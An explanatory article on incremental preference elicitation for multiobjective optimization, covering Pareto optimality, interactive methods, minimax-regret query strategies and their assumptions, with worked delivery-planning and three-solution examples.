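# Incremental preference elicitation and the limits of automating it

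## What is incremental preference elicitation, and what would full automation of it mean?

Incremental preference elicitation is a way of choosing a solution to a problem with conflicting objectives. A computer asks the person whose preferences matter one question at a time and stops once the answers identify a good solution, usually well before they fully determine the person's preferences. The method comes from operations research and artificial intelligence. It combines finding out what someone wants with computing the solution that fits, which analysts used to do separately.

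Suppose a manager at a food-delivery company has to choose a plan for the evening's orders. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) lists the assignment of couriers to orders at Just Eat Takeaway among the decisions that trade cost against service quality and reliability. In this example, which uses invented figures, the planning software has found five feasible plans.

| Plan | Cost (€) | Total lateness (minutes) |
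| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 400 |
| B | 1,000 | 240 |
| C | 1,110 | 200 |
| D | 1,200 | 140 |
| E | 1,250 | 260 |

Plan E can be ruled out because B is cheaper and has fewer late minutes. None of the other four plans beats another on both counts. Moving from A to B costs €100 and saves 160 late minutes, while moving from B to D costs €200 and saves another 100. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how much a late minute matters compared with a euro, which the table doesn't show. An owner short of cash and an owner losing customers to a more punctual rival could reasonably choose different plans from the same four.

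The two numbers beside each plan are its objective values. A plan is Pareto-optimal if every feasible plan that does better on one objective does worse on another. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) defines this formally for objectives f₁, …, fₖ to be minimised: x* is Pareto-optimal if no feasible x has fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x*) for every i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(x*) for at least one j. Plans A to D are all Pareto-optimal. Without information about preferences, we know only that the best solution is among the Pareto-optimal ones, as Benabbou and Lust note in work on spanning trees and travelling-salesman tours. The decision maker is the person whose preferences determine which one is best.

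To compute with preferences, analysts usually assume a scalarising function, a formula that turns several objective values into one score. The simplest is a weighted sum. Benabbou and Perny (2018), in *Interactive resolution of multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems by incremental elicitation*, write it as f_ω(x) = ω₁x₁ + … + ω_q x_q, where xⱼ is the value of solution x on criterion j and ωⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights are positive and add up to one, and a lower score is better. The weights are the preference parameters, the unknown numbers that the questions are meant to narrow down. With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights matters, so the manager's score can be cost + p × lateness, where p is the price in euros that the manager puts on a late minute. Plan A scores best when p is below €0.625, plan B when p is between €0.625 and €2, and plan D when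 p is above €2.

Plan C is Pareto-optimal, yet at any price at least one of B and D beats it. Ceyhan notes that weighted sums generally recover only some of the Pareto-optimal points, while other scalarising functions can reach them all. A manager who believes that customers will put up with at most 200 late minutes in an evening may well want C. But preferring C to B would require p to be at least €2.75, and preferring C to D would require it to be at most €1.50, so no price fits both preferences. Choosing a formula therefore means making an assumption about the person's preferences, and a wrong formula can make a sensible person look inconsistent.

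### Before, after or during the search

People can state their preferences before, after or during the computer's search for solutions. The manager might set p in advance and let the solver return a single plan. This simplifies the solver's task, and Ceyhan describes it as common practice. But people tend to describe what they want qualitatively, and the effect of a numerical weight is hard to predict because it depends on scales, units and the available trade-offs. In the delivery example, raising p from €0.70 to €1.90 changes nothing, but raising it further to €2.10 adds €200 to the bill.

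Asking afterwards avoids the guesswork, because the software computes the Pareto-optimal solutions and the manager picks one. This works well with four plans, but with continuous decision variables there are infinitely many solutions to pick from. Even in finite problems the list can be too long to choose from. Benabbou and Perny point out that in some families of route-finding problems, the number of Pareto-optimal cost combinations grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

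Methods that ask during the search alternate between questions and computation. The decision maker reacts to one or a few solutions, and the computer uses the reaction to choose where to search next. Miettinen and colleagues give a computational reason for this, that there is no need to compute solutions the decision maker would never consider, and a cognitive one, that the person compares only a few solutions at a time. They particularly emphasize learning. A manager who asks for 100 late minutes at €1,000 and gets back plan B learns something about the problem and may revise the request. They therefore argue that interactive methods should aim at "psychological convergence", the point at which the person is convinced, more than at mathematical convergence. Incremental preference elicitation belongs to this family, but it puts much more emphasis on proving mathematically that the chosen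 solution is good.

### What the early interactive methods required of people

Benayoun, de Montgolfier, Tergny and colleagues (1971), in *Linear programming with multiple objective functions*, alternated between computation and decision phases. In their step method (STEM), the decision maker looks at a compromise solution, says which objectives already have acceptable values, and states how much those can worsen so that the others can improve. Shown plan B, the manager might call the cost acceptable and let it rise to €1,150. The least late plan within that limit is C, which no weighted sum could find.

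Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (1972), needed more precise answers. Their decision maker states marginal rates of substitution at the current solution, such as how much extra cost would exactly cancel out the benefit of a small cut in lateness. With k objectives, the person gives k − 1 rates in every round. The computer derives a direction from these rates, and the person chooses how far to move in it. The method was originally applied to running an academic department. Miettinen and colleagues find it convincing in theory but less promising in practice, since people have to supply the rates consistently and correctly each time.

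In *An interactive programming method for solving the multiple criteria problem*, Zionts and Wallenius (1976) reduced the decision maker's answers to yes or no. The program proposes a trade-off, the decision maker says whether it is attractive, and the program infers weights that fit the replies. Zionts and Wallenius assume that the person's overall utility is a linear function of the objectives, or more generally a concave one, even if the person could not write it down. This is probably the early method most similar to incremental elicitation.

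Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, wanted decision makers to be able to express their preferences without weights. He doubted that people think in trade-offs. When he went shopping, he wrote, he had to get milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and might add a toy if there was money left; he did not rank bundles of commodities. In his approach, the decision maker names a desired level for each objective, together called a reference point, and the computer returns a Pareto-optimal solution close to it. One way to find such a solution, given by Miettinen and colleagues, is to minimise the largest of the terms wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − zᵢ), where zᵢ is the desired level of objective i and wᵢ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose the manager aims for €1,100 and 200 minutes, but no plan achieves both. If each objective is scaled by its range across plans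 A to D, the nearest plan is C, which misses the cost target by €10. The analyst then reports that this is the best the model allows and asks whether the manager accepts it.

Wierzbicki also worried that a senior decision maker who is asked many questions about which alternative is better might simply "send the analyst back to where he belongs". Incremental elicitation relies on such questions, which is one reason it matters so much to ask few of them.

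Miettinen and colleagues sort interactive methods by whether a formula for the decision maker's preferences would be enough to work out the decision maker's answers. It would be enough for comparisons between solutions and for marginal rates of substitution, but not for STEM or for reference points, because a formula that ranks solutions does not determine which target to name next. A program with a correct formula could therefore replace the decision maker in some methods but not in others. Methods of the second kind can still suit people well. GUESS, in which the decision maker does little more than name one target after another, performed surprisingly well in several comparisons. Miettinen and colleagues suspect that this is because it is simple and flexible, since people seem to prefer methods in which they feel in control.

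### Learning the preference, or only enough to choose

Benabbou and Perny say the incremental approach aims to find the optimal choice "without fully specifying the decision model". The computer tracks the admissible set, which contains all preference parameters, such as weight vectors, that are consistent with the answers so far. In each query, the computer usually asks the decision maker which of two solutions is better. If the decision maker considers x at least as good as y, the computer removes every weight vector that gives y the better score.

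At the start, p could be any positive number. Suppose the manager prefers B to D, which rules out prices above €2, and then prefers B to A, which rules out prices below €0.625. Plan B has the best score everywhere in the remaining range, so two answers settle the choice, even though the highest price still possible is more than three times the lowest. In larger problems it often makes sense to stop a little earlier. *RIGA* (2023), a genetic algorithm built on this approach, follows the usual rule of asking questions until the minimax regret, a bound on how much worse the recommended solution could be than the best one, falls below a chosen tolerance.

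Full identification instead aims to learn the preference parameters themselves to a set accuracy. The manager would have to give four more answers to narrow p to a ten-cent range, even if each one halved the remaining range, and none of them could change tonight's plan.

Learning the parameters is still useful when the available options may change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh the goals of the US system for allocating donor hearts, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, better outcomes after transplantation and equity. Participants compared hypothetical results for the whole system rather than choosing which of two patients should get a heart. These results did not have to be achievable under any existing allocation rule, because what is achievable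 shifts with the patient population, the supply of donors and clinical practice, and the researchers wanted weights that they could apply to future options as well as present ones. Participants answered roughly 40 queries each on average. The researchers also show that the number of comparisons needed to learn a linear utility over d objectives to within an error ε grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy requires more questions, and more still when there are more objectives.

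The delivery manager's two answers are not durable in this way. If a plan costing €1,100 with 160 late minutes became available tomorrow, the choice between it and B would depend on whether p is above or below €1.25, and the manager has never considered anything close to that question.

### Five tasks, and who does them

Interactive methods mostly follow the same cycle. In the outline that Miettinen and colleagues give, the computer works out the range of each objective and produces a first solution; the decision maker supplies some preference information; the computer produces new solutions; the decision maker picks the best so far, and either stops or goes round again. That outline starts from a problem that somebody has already posed. To see what a machine could take over, it helps to count that earlier work too, and to divide the whole into five tasks:

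1. Stating the objectives. Someone decides that cost and lateness count, how to measure them, and whether anything else, such as the couriers' hours, belongs on the list.
2. Generating candidates, which means finding feasible solutions that are Pareto-optimal or close to it.
3. Choosing questions, for instance B against D before B against A.
4. Answering them.
5. Deciding to stop and accept the solution.

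The last task, deciding when to stop, depends partly on the decision maker. Miettinen and colleagues distinguish three ways a session can end: the decision maker finds a desirable solution, the decision maker gets tired, or the algorithm meets its stopping rule. They add that in the third case, one still has to check that the decision maker agrees to stop.

Computers have long generated the candidates, and in incremental elicitation they also choose the questions. In Ceyhan's ParetoChat, a recent system, a large language model translates a request in ordinary words into the parameters of a scalarising function, passes them to a solver, and explains the resulting solution. The user cannot change the objectives or add constraints through the chat, and the session runs until the user ends it. People still state the objectives, judge the solutions and accept one. In the paper's simulations, however,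 a second language model takes the user's place, and Ceyhan grades the outcome against a value function that the interactive methods under test cannot access. A program that answers preference questions in a person's place is an artificial decision maker, and when one is used, people only state the objectives and accept the final solution.

Full automation means that a machine does all five. The machine would state the objectives, answer its own questions and accept the result, and the solution would still have to be the best one by the decision maker's preferences. Without that requirement, removing the person would be easy. Miettinen and colleagues mention a class of "no-preference" methods that use no preference information at all, but such a method gives no reason to think its solution is the one this particular manager wanted.

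The same tasks arise in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a system's behaviour, often by picking the better of two responses. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores any piece of behaviour. They then train the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, to get high scores. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. The reward model plays the same role as the delivery manager's weighted sum, except that it must score a continuing stream of new outputs, while the manager's formula had five plans to rank.

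## How can a few answers settle a choice while the preference stays mostly unknown?

In the delivery example, two answers settled the choice of plan B, although how much a late minute mattered was still largely unknown. Anyone can check this by hand for four plans. For thousands of solutions, the computer needs a measure of how much the decision maker could lose because the weights are still uncertain. Research on incremental elicitation commonly uses minimax regret for this.

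Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared ways of choosing questions so that minimax regret falls quickly. They used standard gambles, which ask a person to choose between a certain outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, studied problems such as configuring a product, where fixed rules determine which combinations of features are possible. They argue that a very partial description of a person's preferences is enough for an optimal or near-optimal decision in many cases, perhaps most. Preferences among products that can't be built don't directly affect the choice, and exact preferences aren't needed among products that are already provably worse than another. They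 add that finding the best product can take far more information than finding one nearly as good.

### What an answer rules out

Suppose all objectives are costs and the decision maker says that x is at least as good as y. If a weighted sum describes the person's preferences, then f_ω(x) ≤ f_ω(y), which is the same as

ω₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + ω_q(x_q − y_q) ≤ 0.

The costs of x and y are known numbers, so this is a linear inequality in the weights. It keeps only the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary. With two objectives, the admissible set is an interval, and an answer can cut off one end. With three, it starts as a triangle, because any two weights determine the third, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. After any number of answers, the admissible set is still a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents, so linear programming can quickly find the largest value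 of a linear function over it.

The scalarising function must be linear in its parameters but not necessarily in the costs. An ordered weighted average, for example, attaches its weights to the largest cost, the second largest and so on, whichever objectives these belong to. If a solution costs 2 on one objective and 10 on the other, and v is the weight of the larger cost, the score is 10v + 2(1 − v), which is linear in v. *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems* (Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani, 2017) uses the same property for the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of objectives and can therefore represent objectives that reinforce or partly replace each other. The answers still produce linear constraints, but there are many more unknowns. With six objectives, a weighted sum has five free weights and a general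 Choquet integral has 62.

### Measuring what could still go wrong

Let X be the set of available solutions and Ω the admissible set. The definitions of regret build on one another. The pairwise max regret of x against y is

PMR(x, y, Ω) = max over ω in Ω of [f_ω(x) − f_ω(y)].

This is the most that the decision maker could lose by getting x instead of y, given the answers so far. If it is zero or negative, x is at least as good as y for every admissible weight vector. The max regret of x is its pairwise max regret against the worst possible rival:

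MR(x, X, Ω) = max over y in X of PMR(x, y, Ω).

The minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any solution achieves:

mMR(X, Ω) = min over x in X of MR(x, X, Ω).

The computer recommends a solution with the smallest max regret. Boutilier and colleagues describe it as the solution we would regret least if an adversary could choose any utility function for the person that fits what we already know. Questioning can stop once the minimax regret is at or below the tolerance δ, because no other solution can then be better than the recommended one by more than δ. If the minimax regret is zero, the recommended solution is optimal. Other stopping rules weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it.

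Minimax regret never rises as answers arrive. An answer can only remove weight vectors, and the maximum of a function over part of a set can't exceed its maximum over the whole set. So every pairwise max regret stays the same or falls, and so do every solution's max regret and the smallest of these, which is the minimax regret. But an answer may leave minimax regret unchanged. For example, if one solution Pareto-dominates another, asking which is preferred removes no weight vectors, because every admissible one already implies the answer.

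The Current Solution Strategy (CSS) avoids such wasted questions by asking the decision maker to compare the recommended solution x* with its strongest rival y*, the solution against which x* has the largest pairwise max regret. Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategy mostly with questions about upper and lower bounds on single utility parameters. In their experiments, it worked much better than repeatedly halving the largest remaining range of uncertainty, although the halving rule had the stronger theoretical guarantee. Benabbou and Perny use the strategy with comparisons between solutions.

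They also prove that the procedure must end when the number of solutions is finite. As long as the minimax regret is above the tolerance, the computer can choose x* and y* so that each is better than the other for some admissible weights. If y* were at least as good as x* for all admissible weights, the computer could recommend y* instead. The decision maker's answer removes every weight vector for which the rejected solution is strictly better. One of the two pairwise max regrets therefore drops to zero or below, and it stays there because the admissible set only shrinks. The same pair can never come up again, and n solutions form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

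This limit is very loose. In one comparison in *RIGA*, the computer generated good round trips through 50 cities with six objectives, then applied the strategy to 3,000 of them. These trips form about 4.5 million pairs, but the strategy needed only 31 queries on average because one answer can settle a great many pairs at once.

### Three solutions and two answers

Suppose there are three solutions, A = (2, 10), B = (5, 5) and C = (9, 3), where the numbers are two costs. The first cost has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, so the scores are 10 − 8w for A, 5 for B and 3 + 6w for C, and lower is better. Suppose also that the decision maker's actual value of w is 0.45, which the computer doesn't have. Then A scores 6.4, B scores 5 and C scores 5.7, so B is the best choice.

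At the start w can be anything from 0 to 1. The pairwise max regrets are as follows.

| If the computer recommends | Against A | Against B | Against C | Max regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | – | 2 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 4 | – | 7 |

A's score exceeds C's by 7 − 14w, for instance, which is largest at w = 0. Someone who cared only about the second cost would lose 7 by getting A instead of C. B has the lowest max regret, so the computer recommends it for now. B's regret is largest against A, so the first query is whether B or A is better. The decision maker prefers B, so 5 ≤ 10 − 8w, which means w is at most 0.625.

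The recommendation now moves to C, which has the lowest max regret, even though the decision maker has just favored B. The answer ruled out the high values of w, where C did badly, so C's max regret falls from 7 to 1.75. B's max regret falls only to 2, because a person with w = 0 would still lose that much by getting B instead of C.

A and B tie as C's strongest rival because their scores are equal at w = 0.625. The strategy chooses arbitrarily between them. If it chooses B, the decision maker again prefers B, so 5 ≤ 3 + 6w and w is at least 1/3. Between 1/3 and 0.625, B is at least as good as both A and C.

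| Admissible w | Max regret of A | Max regret of B | Max regret of C | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | B |
| 0 to 0.625 | 7 | 2 | 1.75 | C |
| 1/3 to 0.625 | 2.33 | 0 | 1.75 | B |

Two answers have settled the choice, though 29% of the weight range is still possible. They don't determine whether w is 0.35 or 0.6, but the choice is the same either way.

How the tie is broken slightly affects the number of queries. If the computer had asked about C and A, this decision maker would have preferred C, which implies that w is at most 0.5. The minimax regret would then have been 1, and settling the choice would have taken a third query, between C and B.

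With a tolerance of 2, questioning would have stopped after the first answer, when the minimax regret was 1.75. The computer would have recommended C, although B is best for this person. C is 0.7 worse than B for them, which is within the tolerance. B also met the tolerance, with a max regret of exactly 2, but C's was slightly lower. A positive tolerance limits how bad the recommendation can be, but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. The tolerance also has to be set in the units of the score, which may mean little to the decision maker. Benabbou and Perny would ideally continue until the minimax regret is zero, but they consider a positive tolerance often more efficient because it requires fewer questions.

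### When nobody can list the solutions

For three solutions, the computer had to calculate six pairwise max regrets. For n solutions, it has to calculate n(n − 1), solving a linear program for each, and it may have to recalculate them after every answer. Shortcuts help, but in the worst case the work still grows with the square of n.

In combinatorial problems, where a solution consists of many smaller choices, the difficulty is the number of possible solutions. Suppose a company wants to connect 50 sites with as few cables as possible. Such a network is a spanning tree, and if a cable can join any two sites, there are 50⁴⁸ of them, more than 10⁸¹. Even the Pareto-optimal trees can be too numerous to list.

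Benabbou and Perny therefore ask questions while the algorithm is still building a solution. They do this in three standard algorithms: dynamic programming, greedy search, and branch and bound.

Their dynamic programming method looks for a path through a network where each path has several costs, such as travel time, distance and toll. It extends partial paths step by step and discards those that can't be part of a good route. If the weights on the costs were known, it would keep only the partial path with the lowest weighted cost to each node. With unknown weights, it can discard a partial path if, for every admissible weight vector, some other path to the same node has a weighted cost lower by more than the tolerance. That other path can differ from one weight vector to the next. In one of their examples with a tolerance of zero, three partial paths reach the same node at costs of (5, 6),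 (8, 2) and (3, 7). No path Pareto-dominates another, but the first can still be discarded. The second has a lower weighted cost than the first whenever the weight of the first cost is below 4/7, and the third does whenever it is above 1/3, so at least one of them beats the first at every weight. Costs add up along a path, so any continuation adds the same amount to all three and doesn't change how they compare. Later answers can't make the deletion wrong, because they only shrink the set of admissible weights.

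When to ask questions is a separate choice. Benabbou and Perny tested asking which partial path to extend, and waiting to ask until the search had found competing complete paths. For comparison, they computed all Pareto-optimal paths first and asked questions afterwards. With 200 nodes and five objectives, asking afterwards took 23.5 queries and more than three hours on average. Asking about partial paths took 28 queries but only about two minutes. Waiting for complete paths took 13 queries but ten hours. Few decision makers would stay available for ten hours to avoid 15 questions, so the fastest method is probably the least burdensome here, even though it needs the most queries.

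The greedy method builds spanning trees. Prim's algorithm, the standard version for a single objective, starts at one node and keeps adding the best link to a node that isn't yet connected. When the weights on the objectives are unknown, it may be unclear which link is best. The interactive version then asks the decision maker to compare links until one has a max regret below that step's share of the tolerance δ. The finished tree is within the tolerance because any other spanning tree can be turned into it one link at a time, each exchange loses at most the share for that step, and the shares add up to δ. In tests with 100 nodes and four objectives, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced the average number of queries from 20 to 12 but increased the time from about two minutes to almost four, because fewer answers leave a larger admissible set and more to calculate.

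Branch and bound handles assignments, such as which worker gets which task. The algorithm splits the possible assignments into those that contain a particular pairing and those that don't, then splits each part again, and tries to discard whole branches. To test a branch, Benabbou and Perny compare it with all the assignments found so far:

SR(S, T, Ω) = max over ω in Ω of [min over x in S of f_ω(x) − min over y in T of f_ω(y)],

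where S contains the assignments found so far and T contains those in the branch. If this setwise max regret is below −δ, then for every admissible weight vector something in S is better than everything in T by more than the tolerance, and the branch can go. Whenever a newly found assignment pushes the minimax regret within S above the tolerance, the computer asks questions until it is low enough again. In a small example with four agents and four items, three answers are enough to choose among 24 assignments, and the weight of the first cost could still be anywhere from 3/16 to 3/7.

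The method slows down abruptly when each agent can take a larger share of the items. With 50 nodes and five objectives, it took about five seconds on average when the limit was 10% and nine hours when it was 20%, although the number of queries rose only from 13.5 to 20.4.

### Asking at the corners

In *An Interactive Polyhedral Approach for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Incomplete Preference Information*, Benabbou and Lust (2019) work with the corners, or extreme points, of the admissible set. Each corner is a complete weight vector, so an existing single-objective solver can find the best solution for it. The computer then calculates the minimax regret among these solutions. If the regret is above the tolerance, the decision maker compares two of the solutions, and the answer cuts the admissible set, creating new corners.

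In the example with A, B and C, the first corners are w = 0, where C is the best solution, and w = 1, where A is. The decision maker prefers C to A, so w is at most 0.5. At the new corner, w = 0.5, B scores 5 and the other two score 6, so the solver finds B. The decision maker then prefers B to C, so w is at least 1/3 and B's max regret is zero. This again takes two answers, and nobody had to list B in advance.

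Comparing x* with a few corner solutions can show that it is at most δ worse than any of 10⁸¹ others, because the score is linear in the weights. Every admissible weight vector ω is an average of the corners, ω = λ₁ω¹ + … + λ_Kωᴷ, where the λs are non-negative and add up to one. For any solution x, the gap f_ω(x*) − f_ω(x) is the same average of the gaps at the corners. At corner k, no solution scores lower than the solver's result xᵏ, so the gap there is at most the gap between x* and xᵏ. The stopping rule ensures that this is at most δ at every corner, so the average is too. The argument holds only if the solver finds the true optimum at each corner.

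Benabbou and Lust compared this method with the greedy one on spanning trees with 100 nodes and six objectives. The greedy method needed 146 queries on average with CSS and 94 when it asked about the two options with the most distant costs. The corner method needed 76 queries with CSS and 49 with the most distant pair. It had typically found the decision maker's preferred tree about ten queries before it finished, and the remaining answers only proved that this tree was the best. With a tolerance of 0.1, the corner method needed at most 20 queries in all the spanning-tree tests.

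CSS did worse here than choosing pairs at random, which took 52 queries. Benabbou and Lust found hardly any difference during the first 20 queries, but CSS's questions later became less informative. When the recommended solution stays the same after an answer, CSS includes it in the next question too, while the other rules bring in solutions about which the computer has less information. If the decision maker answered only a handful of questions, the greedy method's solutions were closer to the optimum.

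The corner method's main weakness is that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. For round trips through 100 cities with six objectives, the computer had to solve an average of about 1,000 travelling-salesman problems per session.

### Giving up the proof to save time

*RIGA* reduces this work by sampling weight vectors from the admissible set. It starts with the set's corners and the best solution at each. It then averages pairs of existing weight vectors to create new ones, changes some of them slightly at random, and uses a solver to find a good solution for each. Because the admissible set is convex, the average of two admissible vectors is always admissible. The decision maker answers CSS questions until the minimax regret within the current collection of solutions is below the tolerance. The solutions closest to the winner go into the next round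 with their weight vectors, and the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds.

Genetic algorithms usually recombine solutions. On knapsack problems with five objectives, where the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a limit, a version of RIGA that did this was 5.4% from the optimum. Recombining the weights instead reduced the error to 0.09%.

With six objectives and 100 items, RIGA took 0.4 seconds, while the corner method took 27 seconds and needed almost twice as many questions. RIGA's average error was larger, at 0.71% against 0.19%, because its regret calculation covers only the solutions in the current collection and leaves out any better solution that the sampling missed. RIGA has a polynomial limit on the number of queries but no guarantee on the quality of the result.

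The table gives average results for some of the larger tests, all of which used weighted sums. The tolerances and computers differed between tests, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | Source | Problem | Objectives | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic programming, asking about partial paths | Benabbou and Perny | Path, 500 nodes | 3 | 10.6 | 5.8 min |
| Dynamic programming, asking about complete paths | Benabbou and Perny | Path, 500 nodes | 3 | 8.3 | 154 min |
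| Greedy search | Benabbou and Perny | Spanning tree, 100 nodes | 6 | 33.0 | 12.5 min |
| Branch and bound | Benabbou and Perny | Assignment, 50 nodes | 3 | 11.8 | 79 min |
| Corners, most distant pair | Benabbou and Lust | Spanning tree, 100 nodes | 6 | 49.1 | 52 s |
| Corners, most distant pair | Benabbou and Lust | Round trip, 100 cities | 6 | 41.7 | 9.8 min |
| Genetic algorithm | *RIGA* | Knapsack, 100 items | 6 | 14.1 | 0.4 s |
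| Genetic algorithm with heuristic solver | *RIGA* | Round trip, 300 cities | 6 | 24.1 | 3.1 min |

The number of questions depends much more on the number of objectives than on the size of the problem. With six objectives, the corner method needed 43 queries for spanning trees with 50 nodes and 49 for those with 100 nodes. With two objectives and 100 nodes, it needed fewer than nine. This makes sense because a larger network adds solutions but no new preference parameters.

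### What the guarantee assumes

In all of these tests, the decision maker was a program with randomly chosen hidden weights. It answered every question correctly according to the same kind of formula that the method assumed. The results therefore show how few questions are enough when the formula is right and the answers contain no errors. A small minimax regret proves that the recommended option is close to the best only under those same two assumptions. Benabbou and colleagues also point to some evidence from real people, in a user study of UTPref, a prototype that elicits preferences by reducing regret.

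If the computer uses the wrong formula, it can recommend the wrong plan even when its calculated regret is zero. The delivery manager, for example, will accept at most 200 late minutes and therefore wants plan C, the cheapest that qualifies. Suppose the computer uses a weighted sum and first asks about plans B and D. The manager truthfully answers that D is better, because B has 240 late minutes. Under a weighted sum, that answer implies that avoiding a late minute is worth at least €2, and at any such price D scores at least as well as every other plan. The minimax regret is now zero, so the computer stops after one question, without ever showing the manager plan C, and recommends D, which costs €90 more than C.

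A more flexible formula reduces this risk but makes elicitation harder. On the 300-city problems with six objectives, RIGA needed 24 queries for a weighted sum and 32 for a Choquet integral, even in a restricted version that considers only single objectives and pairs. With the same kind of Choquet integral, the corner method couldn't finish knapsack problems with four objectives within 30 minutes, because the admissible set had about 4,500 corners after 25 queries. Questions about parts of a solution also become less useful when the solution's value isn't the sum of its parts' values. A person's preference between two cables is then weaker evidence of which complete network they would want.

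Wrong answers can do just as much damage. Suppose the decision maker with w = 0.45 mistakenly chooses A over B in the first question about A, B and C. The computer then restricts w to values of at least 0.625. For all those weights, A is at least as good as B and C, so the minimax regret is zero and questioning stops. The computer certifies A as optimal even though it is the worst of the three for this person.

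The procedure would not reveal the slip. Benabbou and Perny point out that their questionnaires have no redundant questions, to keep them short, so the decision maker never has a chance to contradict an earlier answer. They suggest checking regularly whether the formula still fits the decision maker's stated preferences and revising it if it doesn't, but they expect this to require considerably more questions.

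## Which question is worth asking next, and when is none?

A questionnaire without redundant questions is short, but the computer still has to find questions worth asking. The Current Solution Strategy chooses questions without calculating how much each answer would be worth. If the computer could calculate that, it could use the same calculation to choose the most valuable question each time and to stop when even that question wasn't worth the decision maker's effort.

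The two decisions also affect each other, because the best next question can depend on how many more will follow. The previous section used the solutions A = (2, 10), B = (5, 5) and C = (9, 3), where w is the weight of the first cost. A is better than B when w is above 0.625 and better than C when w is above 0.5. B is better than C when w is above 1/3. This example assumes that every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the answers contain no errors. The minimax regret starts at 3.

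| Query | Minimax regret after the less helpful answer | Average minimax regret after the answer | Average share of the range removed | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1.75 | 1.09 | 47% | 0.95 |
| B or C | 2.33 | 1.56 | 44% | 0.92 |
| A or C | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

"A or C" is the best query in every column. If the decision maker will answer only one question, or if the tolerance is 1, the computer should ask it. But if questioning has to continue until the regret is zero, "A or C" is the worst of the three queries to start with. B could still beat whichever of A and C the decision maker prefers, so the computer always needs a second question. If it asks "A or B" first, the answer A settles the choice at once, and after the answer B, "B or C" settles it. Starting with "A or B" takes 1.625 questions on average.

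### When the measures disagree

In this small example, the columns rank the queries in the same order. They differ when a question concerns something that no longer affects the choice. The delivery manager's two answers were enough to choose plan B but left a wide range of possible prices for a late minute. Asking about the hypothetical plan costing €1,100 with 160 late minutes would now remove almost half of that range and, if all remaining prices are equally likely, provide 0.99 bits of information. But it would not reduce the regret, which is already zero.

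A computer that uses regret to choose questions would stop asking here. One that uses the size of the range or the information gain would continue, which helps only if the available plans may change. Regret also has a weakness, because one answer may have no value by this measure even when two answers together would change the recommendation.

### Cutting the admissible set in half

When only one weight is unknown, the question that halves its range is easy to find. With several unknown weights, the admissible set is a polyhedron, and calculating the volume on each side of every possible cut takes a lot of computation. In the early 2000s, Toubia and colleagues developed an approximation for market research called the polyhedral method. The computer first finds the analytic centre of the admissible set, which is the point whose distances to the flat sides have the largest product. It then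 draws an ellipsoid around the set and finds its longest axis, the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. Finally, it picks two products so that the boundary between preferring one and preferring the other passes through the centre, roughly at right angles to that axis. Whichever product the customer chooses, the answer removes about half of the set and shortens it along that axis.

The method works very well in practice, but nobody had proved that the set must shrink to a point. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) give two reasons for the lack of a proof. First, the computer picks the products by solving two optimisation problems, and the resulting cut may not be perpendicular to the long axis or to the previous cut. Successive cuts can therefore be almost parallel and leave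 the set long in some other direction. Second, the ellipsoid isn't designed to limit the distance from its centre to the farthest point of the set, so its size doesn't bound how fast the set shrinks.

Their own method reverses the order. The computer finds the smallest ball that encloses the admissible set, chooses cuts through its centre that are all at right angles to each other, and only then constructs a pair of products for each cut. With N criteria there are N − 1 free weights, so each round has N − 1 questions. Whatever the answers, the remaining set fits into a ball whose radius is at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times the previous one. If the first ball has radius r and every remaining weight vector has to be within ε of the true one, the number of questions is at most

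(N − 1) × ⌈2 log(2r/ε) / log((N − 1)/(N − 2))⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose we start out knowing only that the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and want a precision of 0.1. The limit is then 16 questions for three criteria and 130 for six. It grows roughly with the square of the number of criteria, faster than the minimum number of comparisons derived in the heart-transplant study.

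This is a worst-case limit for full identification, so it isn't comparable with the 14 to 49 queries that were enough to choose a solution with six objectives in the tests above. Wei and colleagues concede that the required N − 1 cuts in every round may reduce the average progress per question. In their experiments with linear utilities, the new method converged about as fast as the old one. It mainly adds the guarantee, which holds only if every answer is correct.

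The guarantee also depends on being able to ask about invented products. Many pairs of products produce the same cut, and Wei and colleagues discuss which pairs people could compare most easily. For products described by three numerical attributes, a choice between (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4) is equivalent to one between (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). The whole numbers are easier to compare, but the decimals may describe more realistic products.

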